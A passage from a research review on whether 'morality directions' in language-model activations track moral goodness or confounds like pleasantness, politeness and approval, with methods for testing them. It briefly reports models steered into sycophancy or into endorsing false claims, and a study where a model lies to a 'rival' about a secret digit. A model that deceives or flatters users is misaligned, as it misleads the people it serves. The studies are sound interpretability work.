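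The English model scored "They're dying to meet you" at 0.73, while XLM-R scored it at −0.31, perhaps because of the word "dying". Hämmerl and colleagues say a neutral score would arguably be the most correct, since the sentence expresses positive sentiment more than any moral concern. On this view both models were wrong, and the English model's high score is what we would expect from a direction that tracks pleasantness.

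Condemnation caused a similar problem. When Hämmerl and colleagues scored statements from a questionnaire about moral values, some got strongly negative scores even though a person who held the value would agree with them. Several of these statements condemned an act and so used unpleasant words to describe it. The researchers reworded them and reversed the sign of the score. A direction that requires this correction doesn't reliably distinguish statements that condemn cruelty from cruelty itself.

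### What the annotators were asked

Later researchers mostly replaced single verbs with sentences that people had labelled, so part of the problem moved into the labels. Hämmerl and colleagues report that Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts, because its training sets sometimes conflated moral questions with medical advice or sentiment. Researchers also use texts from two collections of this kind, Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, to compute and test morality directions.

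Maxwell Forbes and colleagues built Social Chemistry 101 in 2020 from everyday situations, many of them from Reddit forums and an advice column. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Annotators sorted the rules into morality, social norms, advice and plain description. They also rated the act in each rule from very bad to very good, with "expected" or OK in the middle. A high rating can therefore mean that an act is kind, polite or sensible.

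Besides judging good and bad, annotators answered separate questions about what share of people would probably agree with a rule and how strongly the culture presses people to follow it. Researchers could use these answers to match the two sides of a contrast set, so that good and neutral acts differed less in expected approval. If they use only the good-or-bad rating, the sides can also differ in expected agreement and social pressure.

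The sections of ETHICS, a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measure different things. For the commonsense morality section, crowdworkers wrote short first-person scenarios, which are labeled by whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. The section's longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on whether the poster or someone else behaved like an "asshole", a word that covers obnoxiousness as well as wrongdoing. For the utilitarianism section, annotators ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, so a direction computed from those rankings would track valence by design.

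Many of the short scenarios come in pairs that differ by a few words. In one pair, the narrator shoots at either a paper target or a person the same distance away. In another, the narrator hides either during a game or from a partner angry about being cheated on. The scenarios in each pair have nearly the same topic and length, but the changed words often introduce anger or injury. MoralDirection picked the better scenario in 84.16 percent of 966 pairs, and some of that success may come from the tone of the changed words.

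The ETHICS dataset excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed. This makes its labels more reliable but also ties them to consensus. Acts that are right but unpopular, or wrong but popular, are more likely to divide people than an ordinary theft or rescue, so the filter probably removes many of the cases that could separate morality from approval.

### Good deeds as a steering direction

One of the better controlled recent directions also comes from Social Chemistry 101. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked whether a model's choices depend on what its character did earlier. In each prompt, the model plays a character such as Alex, reads one line about Alex's past conduct, and then picks one of three options in an unrelated situation. In one situation, a utility company has credited Alex €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all of it, half or nothing.

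They took 120 good, 120 neutral and 120 bad deeds from the dataset, each with at least three annotations and 80 percent agreement on the rating. The direction is the mean activation on prompts with a good deed minus the mean on the same prompts with a neutral one. In eight models with one to nine billion parameters, a random good deed from new examples scored higher than a random neutral one between 58.5 and 93.6 percent of the time, depending on the model.

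La Cava and Tagarelli then added the direction to prompts that mentioned only a neutral deed. At a common strength, this raised the probability of the most moral option by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by up to 16.4. In one case, a character could hold a friend's place in a queue for 30 minutes, 15 minutes or not at all. The probability that Gemma 2 2B chose 30 minutes was 30.3 percent without steering, 99.5 percent with the direction added and 0.9 percent with it subtracted.

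La Cava and Tagarelli tested whether pleasantness explained the effect by computing a second direction from favourable events with no moral significance and applying it at the same layer with the same strength. The moral-history direction had a significantly larger effect on the probability of the moral option in 14 of 16 comparisons, two for each model. This is good evidence that the direction contains more than pleasant tone. The comparison somewhat favours the moral-history direction, because they had chosen the layer partly for how well that direction outperformed the second one there on separate data, and they never chose a layer for the second direction's own performance.

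The difference was also much less clear without steering. When the models only read about the events, a good deed had a significantly larger effect than a favourable event in just two of the eight models. Attributing the good deed to someone other than the character weakened its effect in four models, but such deeds still shifted choices in three. Part of the effect may therefore come from the mood of the text or a general reminder of good behaviour, rather than from the character's own record.

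*Echoes of Deeds* has no comparable control for manners or approval. Its neutral deeds include "having an opinion" and "changing your look". Good deeds will more often than these benefit someone who may be grateful, so the direction could track gratitude or likely approval. The choices don't show whether it does, because returning the full €30 is both honest and what most people would approve of. The filters La Cava and Tagarelli describe also don't separate morally good deeds from good manners or good advice.

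### How other recent recipes compare

Other studies from 2026 avoid some of these problems but introduce others. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses the simplest method, a single pair of prompts. It subtracts the activation for a prompt about betrayal from the activation for one about loyalty, then adds the result to the model's activations while the model answers a questionnaire on moral values. With only one pair, incidental differences in wording can't be averaged out, and betrayal is a far more unpleasant subject than loyalty.

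Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five kinds of moral concern, called foundations, using about 200 short scenarios for each. In one version of their method, they subtract the mean activation for breaches of social norms from the mean for violations of one foundation. Because both sets of scenarios describe misconduct, this removes the contrast between nice and nasty conduct that shaped MoralDirection, but it leaves the difference in seriousness between moral and conventional breaches.

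*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* provides evidence that a direction meant to capture the topic of morality also captures some disapproval. The paper computes one direction from unacceptable to acceptable conduct and another from etiquette sentences to moral ones. Adding the second direction made all 14 models more likely to classify a sentence as a moral matter, as intended. But when the models judged conduct, it also lowered their evaluation of every kind of sentence, including purely descriptive ones.

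The table compares the four recipes. "Held fixed" refers to what the design keeps equal on the two sides, and the last column lists what could still enter the direction.

| Source | What is subtracted from what | Held fixed | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* | A prompt about betrayal from one about loyalty | Little beyond the general theme | Pleasantness, approval and any accident of wording |
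| Yu and colleagues | Breaches of social norms from violations of one moral foundation | Format, and the fact that both sides describe misconduct | Severity, unpleasantness and typical subject matter |
| *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* | Unacceptable from acceptable versions of the same sentence, for morality and etiquette together | The rest of the sentence | Manners, by design; also the tone of the changed words and likely approval |
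| La Cava and Tagarelli | Neutral past deeds from good ones | The character, the decision and the options | Manners, gratitude, likely approval and the involvement of other people; some pleasantness, despite the control |

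## How can the moral part of a direction be measured and separated?

Tone, manners and approval can all contribute to a morality direction. The tests below estimate how much, and are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The weaker tests need only a second vector or a sentiment score, while the stronger ones need texts that are high in moral goodness but low in the confound, or the reverse.

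### Comparing two directions

The quickest test is to compute a valence direction from other texts, such as film reviews, and take its cosine with the morality direction. The same test would work for politeness, with a direction computed from courteous and blunt requests. A high cosine suggests that the two directions overlap, but it needs a baseline, because the way researchers build a contrast set can itself make directions similar.

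*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* shows that the measured similarity between directions depends heavily on the neutral sentences used as a baseline. Its six moral directions have an average cosine of 0.26 with one another. Six non-moral directions, for properties such as sentiment, tense and topic, average only 0.013 when each property has its own matched neutral sentences. That average rises to 0.53 when all the non-moral properties share one set, because every direction then includes the same step away from those sentences. The moral directions do seem to share something that the matched non-moral ones lack, but it could be emotional charge. The paper does not include a control with matched pleasant and unpleasant concepts that have no moral significance, which would settle the question.

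A low cosine is not conclusive either. In the two-number model, goodness and valence are at right angles, so their cosine is zero, but a score for pure goodness would still correlate at 0.8 with valence in ordinary text because good deeds tend to be pleasant to read about.

### Subtracting a valence direction

If the two directions overlap, researchers can subtract the overlap. Let *w* be the morality direction and *s* the valence direction, both of length one. Their product *w*·*s* is then their cosine, and

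*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*s*)*s*

is the part of *w* at right angles to *s*. With a cosine of 0.6, this projection removes 0.6² = 0.36, or 36 percent, of the squared length of *w*. The remaining 64 percent corresponds to a vector of length 0.8. In the two-number model, *w* is (0.8, 0.6) and *s* is (0, 1), so *w*′ is (0.8, 0). Scaled back to length one, it is pure goodness, and it ranks the electrician's warning above the car dealer's lie.

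The projection works here because *s* contains only valence. A researcher who computed *s* from stories about kindness and cruelty might instead have obtained (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of this *s* with *w* is 0.96, so projection removes 92 percent of the squared length of *w*. The weight on goodness falls from 0.8 to 0.22, and the weight on valence falls further, to −0.17. Scaled to length one, the result is (0.8, −0.6), so a text scores higher the more unpleasant it is. A landslide (goodness 0, valence −2) scores +1.2, and a thoughtful gift (goodness 1, valence 2) scores −0.4.

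Projection can also remove too little, because valence may not lie along a single line. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) computed a sentiment direction in a sentence-embedding model from each of three text collections, ranging from Facebook posts to 19th-century Danish hymns. Each direction worked nearly as well on the other collections as on its own, and its scores correlated with readers' ratings at 0.64 to 0.70. But the centres of the negative, neutral and positive sentences formed a triangle rather than a line. A morality direction computed from moral and neutral sentences could therefore keep some emotional content after projection. A valence direction computed from film reviews may also capture pleasant wording but miss how bad an event is.

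Researchers can remove unwanted components from the valence direction, *s*, before using it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) subtracts the average activation for negative passages from the average for positive ones, then projects ten other components out of the difference. Removing moral content from *s* in the same way would require a clean morality direction, which is what the researchers are trying to find. It is better to compute *s* from texts with little moral content, such as descriptions of meals and weather.

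### Matching and regression

Researchers can also control for sentiment by matching texts or by regression. In matching, they score every text for sentiment and keep only morally good and bad texts with similar scores, so that the difference between the two groups' mean activations reflects less sentiment. In regression, they keep all the texts and subtract from each activation the part that the text's sentiment score predicts. If the resulting direction still separates new good and bad texts with equal sentiment scores, it tracks something that the scores don't measure.

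Texts with the same sentiment score can still differ in valence, and a direction may be picking up that difference. Suppose the scorer's output correlates at 0.7 with how pleasant readers find a text, about the best that Lyngbaek and colleagues achieved, and its errors are random. If goodness and valence correlate at 0.8 overall, they will still correlate at about 0.69 among texts with the same sentiment score. Matching on human ratings of pleasantness would be better, but people often find an act unpleasant because it is wrong, so the wrong acts left after matching will tend to be unusually mild or charming.

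### What concept erasure guarantees

Linear concept erasure edits activations so that no linear classifier can use them to predict a label, such as pleasant or unpleasant, better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest edit that achieves this. The paper proves that an edit succeeds exactly when it gives the labeled groups the same average activation. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction in which they vary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. According to *MidSteer* (2026), plain projection gives the same result when the activations already average zero and vary equally in all directions.

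A researcher could erase pleasantness and then compute a morality direction from what remains. The erasure guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover pleasantness from the texts used to fit the edit. A nonlinear classifier may still recover it, and even a linear one may do so on new texts. The guarantee also applies to all the fitting texts together, so a linear classifier may still recover pleasantness within the good texts or the bad texts alone.

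Suppose 80 percent of pleasant texts and 20 percent of unpleasant ones describe good deeds. After erasure, any linear score must have the same average for both groups. If good deeds still score 10 points higher than bad ones, the pleasant group gains 6 points on average because it contains more good deeds. To cancel this, pleasant texts must score 6 points lower than unpleasant texts of the same moral standing. This is the same kind of over-correction that the flawed projection produced. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*: when two properties are associated, erasing one across the whole population either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the erased property linearly readable within at least one group.

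The experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays rather than moral texts. It tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the X-rays useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung, which often accompanies a tube. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet classifiers given the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A regression method that subtracts the average difference between X-rays with and without tubes made the tube easier to detect within diagnoses than in the unedited data.

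*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies LEACE so that the edit also preserves how activations vary with a second label, which could be moral goodness. He and colleagues show that this doesn't avoid the conflict, because the method still equalises the averages across the whole population. They instead erase the unwanted property within each group separately. On the X-rays, this kept the linear AUROC for the diagnosis at 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was on average no easier to detect than after LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). Across all patients it was easier to detect (0.857 against 0.804), because the method by design keeps the information that the diagnosis carries about the tube.

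For morality, this would mean erasing valence separately among good texts and among bad ones. The researcher would still need to collect enough unpleasant good deeds and pleasant wrongs to estimate what to erase. In the lung-image study by He and colleagues, only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube but no collapsed lung. Among images without a collapsed lung, a linear classifier could detect the tube slightly better after their method than after LEACE.

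### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, researchers write texts for every combination of moral goodness and the confound. The table gives the scores of three directions in the two-number model, with goodness and valence set to +1 or −1.

| Text | Blend (0.8, 0.6) | Pure goodness (1, 0) | Over-corrected (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant good deed | +1.4 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Unpleasant good deed | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
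| Pleasant wrong | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Unpleasant wrong | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Average for good minus average for bad | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Average for pleasant minus average for unpleasant | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

The last two rows measure the moral effect and the valence effect separately. A test using only unpleasant good deeds and pleasant wrongs would favor the over-corrected direction, which separates them by 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for pure goodness. Its flaw appears in the ordinary cases, pleasant good deeds and unpleasant wrongs, so a test needs all four kinds of text.

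Researchers can also compute a new direction from the crossed texts by subtracting the average activation on all the bad texts from the average on all the good ones. Valence cancels because each group contains equal amounts of pleasant and unpleasant text. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* uses a related design, with moral and etiquette pairs that cross acceptability with the kind of norm.

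Crossing morality with pleasantness does not control for other properties. Pleasant wrongs are often frauds, and unpleasant good deeds are often warnings or rescues, so a direction could pass the test by tracking deceit or danger. Researchers therefore need to include several topics in each combination and test the direction on topics they didn't use to compute it.

### Transfer and control tasks

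In a transfer test, researchers train a probe only on ordinary texts, then apply it unchanged to crossed cases. If the probe relies mainly on valence, it will sort the crossed cases worse than chance. The result also depends on how strong the confound is. The 0.8/0.6 blend sorts the mild crossed cases in the table correctly, but it fails on the electrician and the car dealer, whose words have valences of −2 and +2.

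A probe can fail this test even if the model represents moral goodness separately from valence. If the two nearly always agreed in the probe's training texts, the probe could fit those texts without separating goodness from valence. Researchers can retrain it with some crossed cases included and test it on new ones. If it then succeeds, the activations contain the distinction, and the first probe failed because of its training texts.

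A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to learn almost any labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each distinct word had a random label. The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. They call this 26.0-point gap selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on the real task but 92.8 percent on the control, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

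*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* would have benefited from such a check, because each of its probes has 2,049 parameters and was trained on only 64 sentences. Its perfect scores also come from small test sets, and 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79 percent.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that random labels can't be present in the activations. It reports that its method scored 74.48 percent on random labels, although its other tests suggested that the method could learn little by itself. A label that depends only on the word can be read from any activation that identifies the word.

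Random labels also can't reveal whether a morality probe relies on valence, because they are unrelated to it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a better template. Its probes predict which hidden states will lead a model to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states do so more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

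A researcher could likewise shuffle the labels "good" and "bad" among texts of equal pleasantness. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still use pleasantness but would have no moral differences to learn from. If a probe trained on the original labels performed better, the difference would measure what it detects beyond pleasantness.

### Steering with controls for other judgments

None of the tests so far shows that the model uses the direction. To show this, researchers have to steer or ablate the direction and check whether moral judgments change while non-moral judgments stay the same. If adding a morality direction makes a model rate meals and films more highly, the direction probably tracks a general sense of good and bad. Researchers should also compare the effects with those of a valence direction and a random direction of the same length, since any large enough change to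 the activations can disturb the output.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, one step along the direction from etiquette to moral sentences raised the probability of classifying a sentence as a moral matter by 6 to 39 percentage points. It also lowered the models' evaluations of conduct by 5 to 51 percent of the gap between acceptable and unacceptable versions, which a test of classification alone would have missed. Evaluations fell even where the direction was almost perpendicular to the acceptability direction, with the cosine between the two ranging from −0.47 to −0.01 across models.

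The choice of control judgments affects what researchers find. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods in two models on 17 datasets. They steered toward goals such as less bias and measured ten behaviours they had not targeted, including commonsense moral judgment. Side effects were fairly small on the factual and reasoning tests that earlier studies had typically used, but larger for sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user). Steering along a morality direction may therefore leave scores on a science quiz unchanged but still affect how sycophantic the model is.

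### How pure and reliable are steering vectors?

A single steering vector often contains several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for medical text and for unsafe answers, in two models at two layers each. The researchers steered each model on 128 unrelated instructions, had another model name the main concept that steering added to each answer, and measured how similar these concepts were. In seven of the eight cases, the average similarity was only 0.14 to 0.24. When they used a sparse autoencoder to break the vectors into parts, the average similarity for the parts was 0.29 to 0.55.

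The exception was an unsafe vector with a similarity of 0.504, which mainly represented cyberattacks. So a vector can be consistent but much narrower than its label. Hiramatsu and colleagues also kept only parts that passed a filter for clear and relevant effects, and found that this filter explained some of the improvement.

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to clean concept vectors by amplifying the features that best separate positive examples from negative ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised steering success by 2 to 16 percentage points on six concepts. The method reduces random noise, but it would not remove a confound such as pleasantness. Pleasantness also separates good deeds from bad ones, so the method would probably amplify it.

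A stable vector can still mix morality with other qualities. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 200 to 500 examples in the same prompt format were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99, but changing the format could produce a very different vector. Depending on the behaviour, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on 3 to 50 percent of test questions. It worked better when the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. Researchers can measure this agreement before they steer, but it could also be high for a contrast set in which every good deed is also pleasant.

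Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering can never single out one vector. Some changes to an activation have no effect on later layers, so adding such a change to a steering vector gives a different vector that steers the same way. They steered two models toward five traits, including politeness and positive sentiment, using both a difference of means and a principal component. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but automatic classifiers detected little difference between the resulting outputs.

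The mathematical argument is sound for small changes, but the experiment is less convincing. Two vectors that point away from each other might have similar effects because neither changes the classifier's score much. Venkatesh and Kurapath also added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. In Qwen, one of the two models, this changed the raw next-word scores about as much as steering had, so the classifiers may have missed real differences.

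### Why the moral share has no single value

Even with perfect measurements, "the share of a direction that is moral" has several possible meanings. The 0.8/0.6 blend has 64 percent of its squared length along the moral axis. In ordinary text, where goodness and valence correlate at 0.8, goodness alone predicts 93 percent of the variance in the blend's scores. But valence alone predicts 87 percent, so goodness adds only the remaining 13 percent. These figures differ because most of the variation in ordinary text is common to both properties, and the data don't determine how to divide it between them.

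How much of the variance goodness predicts also depends on the distribution of texts. In a crossed set where goodness and valence are independent and equally variable, goodness predicts 64 percent of the variance whether or not valence is already known. The direction also changes with the texts used to compute it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) computed moral directions from several datasets and compared each with a pooled direction. The cosine with the pooled direction was 0.53 for fables and 0.36 for the ETHICS dataset.

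The estimator and the layer also affect the result. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the average cosine among the moral directions was 0.22 with probes but 0.41 with differences of means. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). The direction that best detects a property is often not the one that best steers the model's behavior on it, so a share measured by detection need not hold for steering. A percentage is meaningful only if the researchers state all of these choices.

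### An adequate test

A convincing test of a morality direction would combine several of these methods:

1. Write texts for all four combinations of right or wrong with pleasant or unpleasant, and do the same for politeness, conventionality and likely approval. Use several topics in each combination, keep lengths similar, and vary the wording separately from the event.
2. Have people who don't know the intended labels rate each text for rightness and for each of these other properties, and say whether anyone was hurt. Keep a text only if they largely agree about its rightness and their other ratings confirm the intended combination. Report who the raters were and how many texts they rejected.
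3. Choose the direction, its sign and the layer on separate texts. Then report the moral effect and the effect of each confound on new topics, for both a probe and a difference of means, at several layers.
4. Compare each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among texts of equal pleasantness, and repeat this for the other confounds.
5. Steer and ablate the direction alongside random, valence and politeness directions of the same length. Measure moral judgments together with judgments of manners, popularity and non-moral quality.
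6. Decide in advance what counts as passing. The direction should rank the crossed cases as the raters do, and a change of tone or manners should shift its scores about as much as it shifts the raters' own moral judgments.

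## Do models place everything good on one axis?

A model might use one scale of good and bad for everything it evaluates, including deeds, films and meals. Tone would then be hard to separate from morality, because the model's representations of the two would overlap.

Two studies have looked for a single axis of goodness. One found an axis that predicts a model's opinions on public issues, its sorting of pleasant and unpleasant words, and its answers to questions about the alphabet. The other varied moral goodness independently of grammar and price. It found that some models mix these qualities up, but mostly in one direction. An immoral act makes a sentence seem less grammatical, while bad grammar hardly changes how immoral the act seems.

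### An axis computed from opinions

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format, the model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it, and in the other, it rated its support from 0 to 9. They computed the axis from 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, took the first principal component at each layer, and set its sign so that higher values meant more support.

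They chose layer 28 of 48, where the axes from the two formats were most alike, with a correlation of 0.761. The first component there explained 26.3 percent of the variance in the activations. The statements' scores on it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choices, while no other component reached 0.3.

They then steered along this axis while the model judged the sentiment of 175 news headlines. The model either answered M for positive and N for negative or gave a rating from 0 to 9. Although the axis was computed from opinions about public issues, adding it made the model judge headlines as more positive, and subtracting it made the judgments more negative.

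Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to goodness, so Lu and colleagues added a control with neutral words. The model saw a row of meaningless characters followed by a choice between two words. Eighty pairs contained a favourable and an unfavourable word, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and another 20 contained two neutral words, such as "apple" and "banana". The order of the words varied, so a general preference for the first option could not explain the result. Steering changed the model's preference strongly in the favourable/unfavourable pairs (a slope of 0.795) and hardly at all in the neutral pairs (0.03, not significantly different from zero). Twenty pairs is a small control, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the neutral pairs, 0.08, is about a tenth of the effect on the other pairs.

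The main findings held in seven more instruction-tuned models, for a total of eight: five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each had a layer, between 42 and 74 percent of the way through the model, where the axes from the two formats correlated at 0.70 or more. Steering along the axis shifted both opinions and judgments of sentiment in all eight.

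### Similar scores from different axes

Lu and colleagues computed two more axes to find out what the first one represents. For a valence axis, they asked the model whether each of 80 words was positive or negative and took the first principal component of the activations. For a truth axis, they asked the model to label 100 claims about the order of two letters, half of them true, as "right" or "wrong", and again took the first principal component.

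The words' scores on the judgment axis correlated at 0.964 with their scores on the valence axis. For the letter claims, the judgment axis correlated at 0.995 with the truth axis, and a similar test with 1,000 sums gave 0.988. Because one axis seemed to cover both "what is good" and "what is true", Lu and colleagues named it the valence-assent axis.

These figures compare scores, but the axes themselves are much less alike. The judgment vector correlates at 0.556 with the valence vector and 0.640 with the truth vector. These correlations approximate cosines, so the judgment vector is about 56 and 50 degrees from them, respectively.

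Scores can agree almost perfectly on different axes if the texts vary mainly along one line. Towns along a straight road that runs east have the same order whether we measure how far east they are or how far northeast. The same arithmetic applies here. Let *c* be the cosine between the two axes, σ the spread of the words along the valence axis, and τ their spread along the part of the judgment axis at right angles to it. Principal component analysis makes these two coordinates uncorrelated across the words, so the scores on the two axes correlate at

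*r* = *c*σ / √(*c*²σ² + (1 − *c*²)τ²).

With *c* = 0.556, this gives 0.964 when τ is 18.5 percent of σ. A ratio this low is easy to reach when a model has to sort words into two groups, because most of the variation will lie between the groups. The correlation of 0.995 with the truth axis requires a ratio of about 8 percent.

The overlap is still considerable, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. But it is partial in all eight models, with correlations between the vectors ranging from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth. It is more accurate to say that several evaluative axes share a component, which dominates whenever the task is to give a favourable or unfavourable verdict.

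### Goodness or the coming answer?

The shared component may reflect the answer the model is about to give more than it reflects goodness. All three axes come from the last token of a prompt that demands an immediate reply, where the model is choosing its next word. The replies are "support" or "oppose", "Positive" or "Negative", and "right" or "wrong", in roughly equal numbers. The largest difference among these activations could be whether the next word amounts to "yes" or "no".

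The letter claims are evidence for this reading. Gemma 2 9B judged only 51 percent of them correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Its scores on the axis predicted its own answers perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000) but predicted whether the claims were true much less well (0.706). In all of the eight models except Qwen2.5 72B, the scores predicted the model's answers better than they predicted the truth. Lu and colleagues accept part of this, which is why they speak of "assent" to a claim rather than truth.

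However, the answer reading can't mean that the axis represents a particular word or letter, because the axis transfers from the letters A and B to numbers, and from there to M and N. Steering also favoured the more pleasant word in the word pairs, where the model wasn't asked for a verdict. Some of these words, such as "correct", express agreement, but others, such as "gain" and "loss", do not.

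A broader version is still possible, in which the axis represents whichever reply is favourable, however the model has to express it. In every question that Lu and colleagues asked about a statement, headline, word or claim, agreement and a favourable verdict went together. Reversed questions would separate the two. For example, the expected answer to "Is it wrong to keep the money from a lost wallet?" is yes, although the deed is bad. This prompt should score high on an axis that represents the coming "yes" and low on one that represents the goodness of the deed.

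*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this kind of ambiguity can mislead. Models played a game in which they were supposed to tell a secret digit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true digit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either. In one model that always lied to the rival, such a probe ranked the rival conversations almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, but its success shows that the true digit could still be read from the model.

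Other work suggests that models can separate truth from affirmative wording. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes in early layers mostly capture polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies something). At layer 7, a polarity direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and a general truth direction explained about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more of it than the polarity direction did. The letter claims of Lu and colleagues are all affirmative, so they cannot be used to distinguish truth from affirmative wording.

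Models also have a valence axis that doesn't depend on any question. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, wrote nine short stories, each meant to evoke one emotion, and had a model produce 50 paraphrases of each. They averaged the last-token activations for each story and took the first principal component of the nine averages. In Qwen3 4B, scores on this axis separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, nearly matching the 0.837 of a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. The correlation between axes was 0.995 among six Qwen3 models, but 0.585 between model families.

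An axis derived from stories that contain no question can't be explained by the model preparing to answer "yes". But nobody has shown that this story axis is the component that the judgment, valence and truth axes share. Until someone compares them, the results of Lu and colleagues could reflect either one general scale of goodness or a valence axis and a separate answer axis that happened to line up on their questions. The same doubt applies to other directions read from the last token before a verdict. One example is the direction that *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* found to shift moral, other normative and descriptive judgments alike.

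Lu and colleagues never computed a morality direction, and support for legal abortion is a poor substitute for one, but their results suggest that steering along a morality direction with a large share of the shared component could make a model more likely to endorse false claims. They steered models that had to write out their reasoning before answering. When pushed toward the wrong answer about whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that "i" comes before "h". When it evaluated 30 debatable claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth, adding the axis moved its answers toward support. At the strongest setting toward support, 36.7 percent of its arguments were sound, compared with 66.7 percent at the strongest setting toward opposition.

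### Good deeds in bad grammar

A crossed design can test whether a model mixes up different kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote four versions each of 17 actions (seven good, three neutral and seven bad), ranging from correct English to a sentence with four or more errors. Moral goodness and grammar vary independently across the resulting 68 sentences.

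Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences on a scale from −10 to +10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. Their average ratings for four of the sentences show how independently the two properties vary.

| Sentence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
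| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −7.45 | −9.20 |

Human ratings of grammar and morality correlated at 0.05 across all 68 sentences, so people can evidently recognise that a sentence about an atrocity is grammatical.

The second set also has 68 sentences, which add an irrelevant object at one of four price levels to each of the 17 actions. The kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe. The seller of fake medicine stands next to a wall clock that may come from IKEA or Patek Philippe. No people rated this set, so the reference values for price are retail prices on a logarithmic scale.

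Cho and colleagues asked each model to rate the sentences for morality, and separately for grammar or for the value of the object. Grammar ratings correlated with moral ratings significantly more strongly than in humans for GPT-3.5 (0.58), Qwen2.5 7B (0.46) and Gemma 2 9B (0.33). The correlation did not differ significantly from the human correlation for Mistral Small 24B (0.17), GPT-4o mini (0.12), Gemini 2.0 (0.08) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.07).

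Individual ratings show the error. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using one's "retirement saving" to fund clean water, although "saving" should be "savings".

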